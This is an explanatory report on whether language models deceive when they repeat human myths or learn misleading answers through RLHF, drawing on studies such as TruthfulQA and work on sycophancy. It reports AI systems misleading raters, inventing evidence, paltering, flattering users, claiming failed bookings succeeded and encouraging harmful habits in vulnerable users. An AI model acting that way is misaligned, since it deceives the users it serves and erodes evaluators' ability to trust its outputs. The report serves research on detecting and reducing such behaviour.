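# Whether an AI System That Reproduces Human Falsehoods Is Deceiving

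## Two ways an AI system comes to mislead people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Some of that text is false and misinforms people who believe it. Researchers disagree about whether such a system deceives its users or just gets things wrong, partly because a system can come to produce the same false sentence in several different ways.

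*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model could come to make the false claim "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety" to a user. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with a plausible continuation based on patterns in its training text. It may have mixed or negative evidence available but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement over accuracy. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user believes in the supplement.

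It is hard to judge whether a model is deceiving people when it copies human falsehoods or agrees with users because training rewarded agreement. An *imitative falsehood* is a false statement that a model makes because such statements are likely in the human text it learned from. *Approval-selected misleading* is misleading behaviour that training kept or strengthened because it raised the scores that raters gave. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for a person, whose scores developers use to train the system. If the user's error helps a model achieve an objective, the model would count as deceiving on most definitions, so that case is useful here mainly for comparison.

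The sentence about the supplement is word for word the same in each case, so reading it isn't enough to tell the cases apart. Shi and colleagues make the same point about their own distinction between *behavioral* deception (a side effect of training) and *strategic* deception (output selected because it advances an objective). They write that the classification depends on the best-supported explanation of why the output misleads and is "not a property of the output itself". They class both copying and rewarded agreement as behavioral, but the two come from different stages of training, which optimize different things.

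### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and train a model to predict what comes next in it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes removing the last word of a sentence and having the model predict it from the words before. The paper also points out that web text is full of factual errors and that the filters developers use to clean it are imperfect.

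Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the quantity that pretraining makes as small as possible, the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A passage of training text is a string of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, each a word or a fragment of one, and xₜ is the token at position t. The term p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, given everything before it. The sum Σₜ runs over all positions in the passage, and E is the average over all passages. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is one, and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Because of the minus sign, the loss is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in the text.

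Suppose that 30% of the relevant passages repeat the myth about the supplement and 70% are accurate. If the model gives the myth a probability q, its average loss on this point is −0.3·log q − 0.7·log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3, at about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). The formula has no term for whether a passage is true. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 0.1 would be more truthful, but its loss would be higher, at about 0.76.

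The loss also has no term for the person who will read the model's answer, or for that person's reaction. Beliefs do enter the training text through the people who wrote it, some of whom presumably thought the supplement worked.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then kept going, with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

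Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training, and in its classic form it belongs to a three-step process. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect judgements from raters, who typically choose between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the judgements now come from other AI models instead of human raters.

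The last step is a compromise. It pushes the average score up, and it charges a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before. Lambert derives the model that strikes this balance exactly:

p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In this formula, x is the user's prompt and y is a complete answer to it. The reference probability p_ref(y|x) is how likely that answer was before training on the scores, and p(y|x) is how likely it is afterwards. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and exp is the exponential function. The positive number β controls how far the probabilities can move from the reference, and when it is small, the scores have the most influence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible answers gives probabilities that add up to one. Real training only approximates this, since reward models learn from a limited number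 of comparisons and the optimisation is never exact.

### The supplement in numbers

In a simplified example, the model can give only two answers, the myth or the truth. We assume that training on example answers did not change the pretrained model's odds, so p_ref is 30% for the myth and 70% for the truth. We set β to 0.1.

If the raters believe the myth, they score it 0.8 and the truth 0.4. The myth's weight is then 0.3 × exp(8), or about 894, and the truth's is 0.7 × exp(4), or about 38. The myth's share of the total weight is about 96%.

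Informed raters would instead score the myth 0.2 and the truth 0.9. The weights become 0.3 × exp(2), about 2.2, for the myth and 0.7 × exp(9), about 5,672, for the truth, so the myth's probability falls to about 0.04%. The table also shows results for a much stronger penalty, β = 1, and for raters with no preference.

| Raters | Score for myth | Score for truth | Myth before tuning | Myth after, β = 0.1 | Myth after, β = 1 |
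|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the myth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 30% | about 96% | about 39% |
| Informed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 30% | about 0.04% | about 18% |
| Score both alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Optimisation can reach 96% even when raters only mildly prefer the myth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning choices between pairs of answers into scores, a gap of 0.4 means that raters pick the myth over the truth about 60% of the time.

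*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule. (Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.) If the myth starts with probability p, the change in its share is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average values of exp(r/β) for the myth and for the truth, divided by the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, the myth's share rises by about 66 percentage points, from 30% to 96%. Whether the myth gains or loses share depends only on the gap, and therefore on the scores. How far it moves also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the pretrained model was already nearly sure of the truth. In this idealised form, RLHF can therefore amplify answers that pretraining made available, but it cannot introduce an answer that the pretrained model would never have given.

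The training text stays the same throughout the example. Changing the raters moves the myth's probability from 96% to 0.04%, while the pretraining figure of 30% depends only on the text. The beliefs of receivers (whoever reads the message and reacts to it) affect the RLHF objective, through the reward r, but not the pretraining objective.

Raters' beliefs affect the system only through the answers they approve of, though, and raters can approve of an answer they don't believe. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The rater may share the mistake, or may know better and still like the answer that feels more supportive. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the score then depends on that person's own misconception. In ordinary use the rater and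 the user are different people, so the system may apply a habit that pleased raters to users who believe something else.

An AI system can learn to mislead people without copying human text. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI researchers used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched from a single camera angle, and the hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, where it looked like it was grasping the ball. The raters approved because they falsely believed the grasp had succeeded, and their approval was the reward. A proof checker or a set of software tests can score an answer without relying on what anyone believes, but no such checker exists for most claims about supplements.

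Collecting more answers does not settle where a falsehood came from. Suppose that 96% of the training text repeated the myth and that raters scored both answers alike. The finished model would again give the myth 96% of the time. Asking it the same question a thousand times would not distinguish it from the model that raters had pushed up from 30% to 96%. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the training text, the ratings or the model from before tuning, or would at least have to vary the question, for example by changing what the user seems to believe.

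### False statements, misleading, lying and deceiving

Everyday English blurs the difference between making a false statement and misleading someone. A *false statement* is untrue, whatever the speaker thinks. For example, a local might tell a traveller that the last bus leaves at last year's time. The statement is false, but it misleads no one if the traveller has just read the new timetable.

To *mislead* someone is to cause or strengthen a false belief in them, by any means and intentionally or not. If a man forgets to switch off his hall light when he goes away, and his neighbour concludes that he is at home, he has misled her without stating anything.

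On the traditional definition that Park and colleagues cite, *lying* is saying something you believe is false with the intent that the listener believe it. A boy who tells his mother that his unopened homework is finished is lying, even if she has seen the blank page and is not fooled. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent and count any assertion the speaker does not believe as a lie.

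*Deceiving* is the contested word. The owner of a car with a failing gearbox tells a buyer, truthfully, that he has never had to repair it, and the buyer concludes that the gearbox is sound. Most people would say the owner deceived the buyer, even though he said nothing false. The man with the hall light also left someone with a false belief, but hardly anyone would say he deceived that person. Deceiving someone takes more than misleading them by mistake, and definitions differ on what else is required.

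A definition of deception must therefore separate deceiving from being mistaken, a requirement this report calls the *error condition*. Kenton and colleagues want this separation for a practical reason. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all. But developers might be able to prevent deception in a narrower sense, if they can change whatever makes it advantageous.

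Shi and colleagues define deception as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs." The word "systematically" excludes occasional mistakes, but the definition still covers a station clock that runs ten minutes slow and misleads passengers every day, which is plainly a case of error. A broad definition may be enough for their purpose of sorting existing tests of AI systems, but it does not settle whether copying a falsehood is deceiving.

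There are four main families of definition:

- Intent-based: the sender means to cause a belief that it takes to be false.
- Effect-based: the statement tends to move people away from the beliefs they would hold if they were well informed.
- Benefit-based: the receiver's response to the misleading message serves the sender.
- Selected function: the behaviour exists because, in the past, its misleading effect caused it to persist or spread.

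Some definitions draw on more than one family. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they apply this definition to copied falsehoods. One of their examples is the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, which comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They argue that a language model is optimised to predict how a text will continue, which is a different goal from describing the world, so it deceives people when its imitation regularly leaves them with false beliefs. They anticipate the objections that the system may not "know" it is spreading false beliefs and that imitating text may seem to be the only way to get accurate answers. They reply to the second objection that the concern begins where imitation reliably leads a system away from the truth.

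The argument seems to prove too much. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text whether the text is true or false, so every sentence a pretrained model produces, including the accurate ones, results from pursuing an "outcome other than the truth." The deceptive sentences then differ only in being regularly false, which is also true of the time shown on the slow clock.

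## What experiments show about copied falsehoods and ratings-driven answers

Counting false answers doesn't show where they came from, so researchers vary the conditions and measure how the errors change. They have studied copying by varying the wording of the questions and the size of the model, and the effect of ratings by varying who gives the scores and how much the scorer can see.

### Questions that invite a misconception

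*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on a model's training distribution.

They contrast this with errors that come from ignorance. When they asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812. The right answer is 152,643, and presumably hardly anyone has written 14,812 in reply to that question. GPT-3 hadn't learned multiplication well enough. But when it answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, it was repeating something people do write.

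Larger models usually fit their training text more closely, including its errors. They should therefore make fewer mistakes like the multiplication one but repeat more misconceptions. Lin and colleagues call the second trend "inverse scaling".

To test the prediction, they wrote short questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects including health, law, conspiracy theories and superstitions. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and threw out the ones it consistently got right. That left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model first, for a total of 817 in 38 categories.

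An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score, so Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative. The table compares the best model result, from the largest GPT-3, with the answers of one person who had internet access and about two minutes per question.

| | Largest GPT-3, best prompt | Human participant |
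|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Larger models were generally less truthful. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of openly available models similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck.

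### Telling copying from ignorance

Lin and colleagues kept many of their questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, so its low score is partly a result of how they chose the questions. The model may have missed some of those questions because of unusual wording rather than because it copied human falsehoods.

TruthfulQA offers several replies to this objection. The GPT-Neo/J models also became less truthful as they got larger, even though they hadn't been used to filter the questions. Rephrasing the questions made little difference to the scores. Larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where they only assigned probabilities to ready-made answers, so the trend did not come from the people grading the written answers.

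The most useful check was a set of *matched control* questions. Lin and colleagues made these by changing one to three words in TruthfulQA questions, keeping their form but turning them into ordinary trivia or common sense. For example, an edit might replace "mirror" with "lightbulb", since there is no popular superstition about smashing lightbulbs. On the control questions, larger models were more truthful in every model family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models scored well.

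The larger models did better on the control questions and worse on the originals, which is what you'd expect if they were learning misconceptions along with everything else. If the models had only lacked knowledge, the larger ones should have done better on both sets, and if the form of the questions had confused them, they should have done badly on both.

This evidence is still indirect because it rests on the pattern of errors, not on a count of how often each myth appears in the training text. Lin and colleagues accept that some subtler weakness, related to the meaning of the questions, is harder to rule out. But human ratings can't explain the result, because the GPT models in the main comparison had not been trained on such ratings through RLHF.

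The prompt, meaning the text that precedes the question, also mattered. The 58% score came from a "helpful" prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful. Different prompts significantly changed how often it gave a truthful answer, but not how often its answer was both truthful and informative. It seems that the better prompts mostly replaced false answers with non-committal ones. (Whether a model in some sense represents the truth while it states a myth is a matter for the intent-based definition.)

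TruthfulQA shows that pretraining alone can produce false statements that would mislead a reader who trusted them. It doesn't show that anyone came to believe a myth, because the authors graded the answers themselves and knew which ones were false.

The original scores are out of date. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. These models did better, though still far worse than the human participant. The test's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model tested today may do well because they were in its training data. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

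### A robot hand and its camera

A high rating can come from a rater who was misled or from one who knew the answer was false but liked it anyway. To show that an answer misled raters, researchers have to compare the raters' judgements with a known right answer, or tell them the truth afterwards and see whether they change their minds.

The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is the oldest well-known example. It came from a project on learning from human judgements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, typically within three to five seconds. Their choices trained a reward model, and the robot's control program learned to produce whatever the model scored highly.

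Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The mistake about the robot hand was different because anybody watching from that camera angle was likely to make it, and always in the hand's favour. More ratings from the same angle would only have reinforced it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the project, reports the incident and the remedy. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. This is good evidence that the hand had misled the raters, because the trick stopped earning approval once they could see the gap between the hand and the ball. The control program also had no human text to copy, since it started from random movements. But OpenAI gives no figures,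 so this is a single anecdote.

A program can score highly in training without fooling a person. In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with an automatic one that compared clips by their real game scores, and they collected all of its comparisons at the start of training. A program playing the video game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that anyone watching would have noticed. The program was exploiting gaps in the reward model, and there was no human rater to mislead or please.

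### When approval rises and accuracy does not

The robot hand experiment did not settle whether language models would learn anything similar from ordinary RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people on two tasks with definite right answers.

In the reading task, a model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. It chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write tests for it. Wen and colleagues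 paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

They trained the reading model in two ways. One version learned from a reward model built on human judgements of this same task, and the other from a general reward model built on the votes of people comparing chatbots online. In all three set-ups, RLHF barely changed how often the model was right. The evaluators' judgements changed much more:

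| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These evaluators were misled, not merely pleased. They were asked to judge whether answers were correct and had a financial incentive to judge accurately, yet after RLHF they more often accepted wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

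The evaluators probably hadn't just become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). A few gullible evaluators can't account for the result either, since 71% to 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up.

RLHF had changed the answers themselves. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its later inventions were more convincing. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them.

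Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. Like the white lines in the robot simulation, this suggests that the weak original scoring was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

An important limitation, however, is that the people misled in this study were not the people whose judgements trained the models. In the programming task, the reward did not use human judgements. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available for that problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests. Its results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

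The study shows that RLHF can produce answers that mislead people. For programming, it does not show that answers earned reward during training because they misled someone. This matters if deception is defined by selected function, because that definition depends on why training kept the behaviour.

### Ratings before and after the facts come out

Newer work examines the rater's beliefs more directly by changing when the rating happens. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where a chatbot can see every product's features but the customer can't. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, has to ask the chatbot which ones have it.

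The researchers trained two versions of the chatbot on ratings from a customer simulated by a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The first version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The second learned from ratings given after the simulated customer found out how the purchase would turn out.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 real people. Each talked to one of the chatbots by choosing from a few set questions, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item.

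| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's first rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is zero for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. People who used the first chatbot scored below zero on average, so they were worse off than if they had bought nothing.

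Customers first rated the two chatbots almost identically, so Liang and colleagues needed the second rating to find that satisfaction with the first chatbot depended on a false belief about the product. This is the clearest evidence so far that people can give a good rating because they were misled, though here too, the people in the study did not supply the training ratings.

The two chatbots learned from the same simulated customer. Liang and colleagues changed what that customer knew when it gave its rating, and the false claims no longer raised it. That fits the idea that training had favoured the false claims because the customer couldn't check them.

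Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked more closely at what these chatbots claimed. (The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.) In 3,600 scenarios, they controlled whether the chatbot's information showed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. Another language model then classified what the chatbot told the customer. The results for Llama-3-8b, a model from Meta, were:

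| Chatbot's information | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Copying can't easily explain the bottom row. The chatbot was given text listing the product's real features, and it isn't a common misconception that this particular television has 8K resolution. Before RLHF, the chatbot mostly reported the features correctly and made false claims in 11.8% of cases. Training on ratings made those false claims nearly six times as common.

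Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts, and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it internally treated as true. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the strength of the correlation between those probabilities and the model's claims, so a score near one means the two are almost uncorrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. Whether the model was deceiving under the intent-based definition depends on whether such probabilities count as beliefs, which is disputed.

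Some of the misleading answers were *paltering*, which means creating a false impression with literally true statements, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the customer's benefit, and the figure for paltering rose from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after it. A test that only checks whether statements are true, as TruthfulQA does, would miss paltering.

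The figures for paltering are less reliable than those for false claims, which can be checked against a list of the product's features. Identifying paltering takes judgement, and the study's human annotators agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The effects were also smaller outside the shopping scenarios. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by 7.9% to 9.9%.

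### Chatbots that treat users differently

A model usually has no information about which paid rater will score its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal things about themselves in conversation, and companies have an interest in training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which are free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the possible effects of this kind of training.

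Researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds on reactions from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot told them about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up bad weather at the destination.

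In another task, users described a harmful habit or urge, such as drug use, and reacted well if the chatbot encouraged it. Not everyone would, so Williams and colleagues ran versions in which only some users did. Short background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

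All of the users were language models, so the study misled no real person. The simulated user in the booking task was misled. It approved because it wrongly believed it had a ticket. In the habit task, the users were mostly pleased rather than misled. They already wanted encouragement and got it, and their approval didn't depend on any mistake about what the chatbot had told them. The same was true of a third task, in which the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions. In a fourth, users were undecided about doing something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Leaving them out could well produce a false belief, but Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up was unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and gave better ratings afterwards.

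Williams and colleagues tried to fix the chatbot's behaviour in the booking task by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. The two behaviours have little in common except that both avoid the bad reaction an honest report of the error would bring. This makes it hard to argue that the chatbot was just repeating a pattern from its original training text, although that text must have given it the means to do both.

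Standard tests can easily miss these changes. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on the trained chatbots and often found no effect. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. In the *RLHS* experiments, training a shop chatbot on immediate ratings moved a general measure of sycophancy only from 0.685 to 0.700 (lower is better), even though the chatbot became far less honest about products. However, Liang and colleagues report that this training made models worse on general tests, including TruthfulQA. None of the training conversations were about popular myths, so a low TruthfulQA score is no longer evidence of copying alone.

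### Winning over an audience

Companies and politicians want sales and votes, and they don't need anyone to rate an answer's accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for a simulated audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates or social media posts about real news stories. The audience chose between two messages, and training reinforced the one the majority preferred.

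The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. But each pair combines figures from different training runs. The table below compares figures from the same run. It covers the training method that generally gave the larger gains, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

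| Setting | Model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but some of the increases were tiny. For Qwen's sales pitches, the increase was about four in a set of 1,024, and the pitches hardly sold better. Llama's social media posts were the exception, becoming more popular and less false. The strongest case is Qwen on social media, where flagged posts nearly tripled.

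It's also unclear whether the false claims were what persuaded people. In one example, a news report said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. The higher number is unlikely to be why anyone preferred the post. The model may have learned a livelier style that strays further from the source and causes errors as a by-product. A made-up selling point is a more plausible reason to buy. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

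The evidence here is about pleasing an audience. El and Zou ran one test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou asked them which description would make them more likely to buy, not what they believed about the product. Nobody checked whether the descriptions they preferred were the false ones.

The best-known case outside a laboratory has the same limitation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

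OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said this addition weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead with the update because users in comparison tests liked it.

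This shows that the effect of ratings also occurs outside simulations, and that a company can miss it even when its own testers are uneasy. It does not show how many users were misled. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, or may enjoy the compliment and discount it, and might press the thumbs-up button either way. Much of the behaviour OpenAI described, such as fuelling anger, need not involve a factual claim. To find out what users believed, OpenAI would have had to ask them, or go back to them once they had seen how things turned out, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers.

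## Deception as the intention to cause a false belief

Suppose OpenAI had gone back to its users and found that the flattery had misled many of them. That would not yet have shown that ChatGPT deceived them, because many philosophers hold that deceiving is something one does on purpose. The philosopher James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It has three conditions:

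- Result: someone ends up with a false belief.
- Disbelief: the sender takes that belief to be false.
- Intention: the sender means to cause it.

The result condition excludes failed attempts. A boy who tells his mother that he has finished his homework is lying if the page is blank, but he doesn't deceive her if she has seen it. The disbelief condition excludes honest mistakes, such as misreading a programme and telling a friend that there is no talk on Friday. The intention condition excludes misunderstandings. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi would reject Paul's belief if she knew about it, but she did not intend to cause it.

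The definition doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. Someone who packs a suitcase in front of a suspected thief, to make the thief think the house will be empty, is deceiving. Deliberately misleading someone with literally true claims, known as paltering, is also deception, so the definition can cover a shop chatbot that misleads customers this way.

Philosophers have proposed several changes to this definition. Thomas Carson discusses a weaker condition, which requires only that the sender does not believe the claim is true, not that they believe it is false. Under this condition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that an unsafe bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. Carson and others also count reinforcing an existing false belief, as sycophantic chatbots often do, as deception.

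Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's broadest definition goes much further, covering anyone who causes or allows a false belief, intentionally or not. Under this definition, a model that repeats a myth to a trusting user deceives that user, but so does the man who forgot to switch off his hall light, if someone concludes that he is home. The definition therefore fails the error condition.

### Testing for intention through behaviour

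These conditions are hard to apply to machines because researchers disagree about what would count as a machine's belief or intention. One solution is to define both through behaviour. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) does this using *structural causal games*, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and pay-offs, with arrows showing what affects what. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and applies them to small games.

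An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. It *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) over another. The test is whether the agent would accept the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A sender *deceives* a target about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it.

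In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

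Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the target sees a defence, there is still a 90% chance that the signaller is strong, so the target does better on average by not attacking. The table gives the signaller's scores for this policy and for the honest alternative of retreating when weak.

| Signaller's policy | Score if strong | Score if weak | Average |
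|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Always defend, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Normally, the signaller does slightly better by always defending than by being honest. If something guaranteed that the target would not attack, honesty would be better and the signaller would switch to it. So when the signaller defended while weak, it intended to prevent an attack.

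When the signaller is weak, the target acts just as it would if it had seen a strong one, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. It therefore has a false belief. The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour doesn't depend on being strong and it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. It meets all the conditions for deceiving the target. (By the same test it doesn't believe that it is weak either, so this definition uses the weaker disbelief condition that Carson discusses.)

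In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) developed the intention test further and tried it on GPT-4. They told the model that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. They also instructed it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user said "apple".

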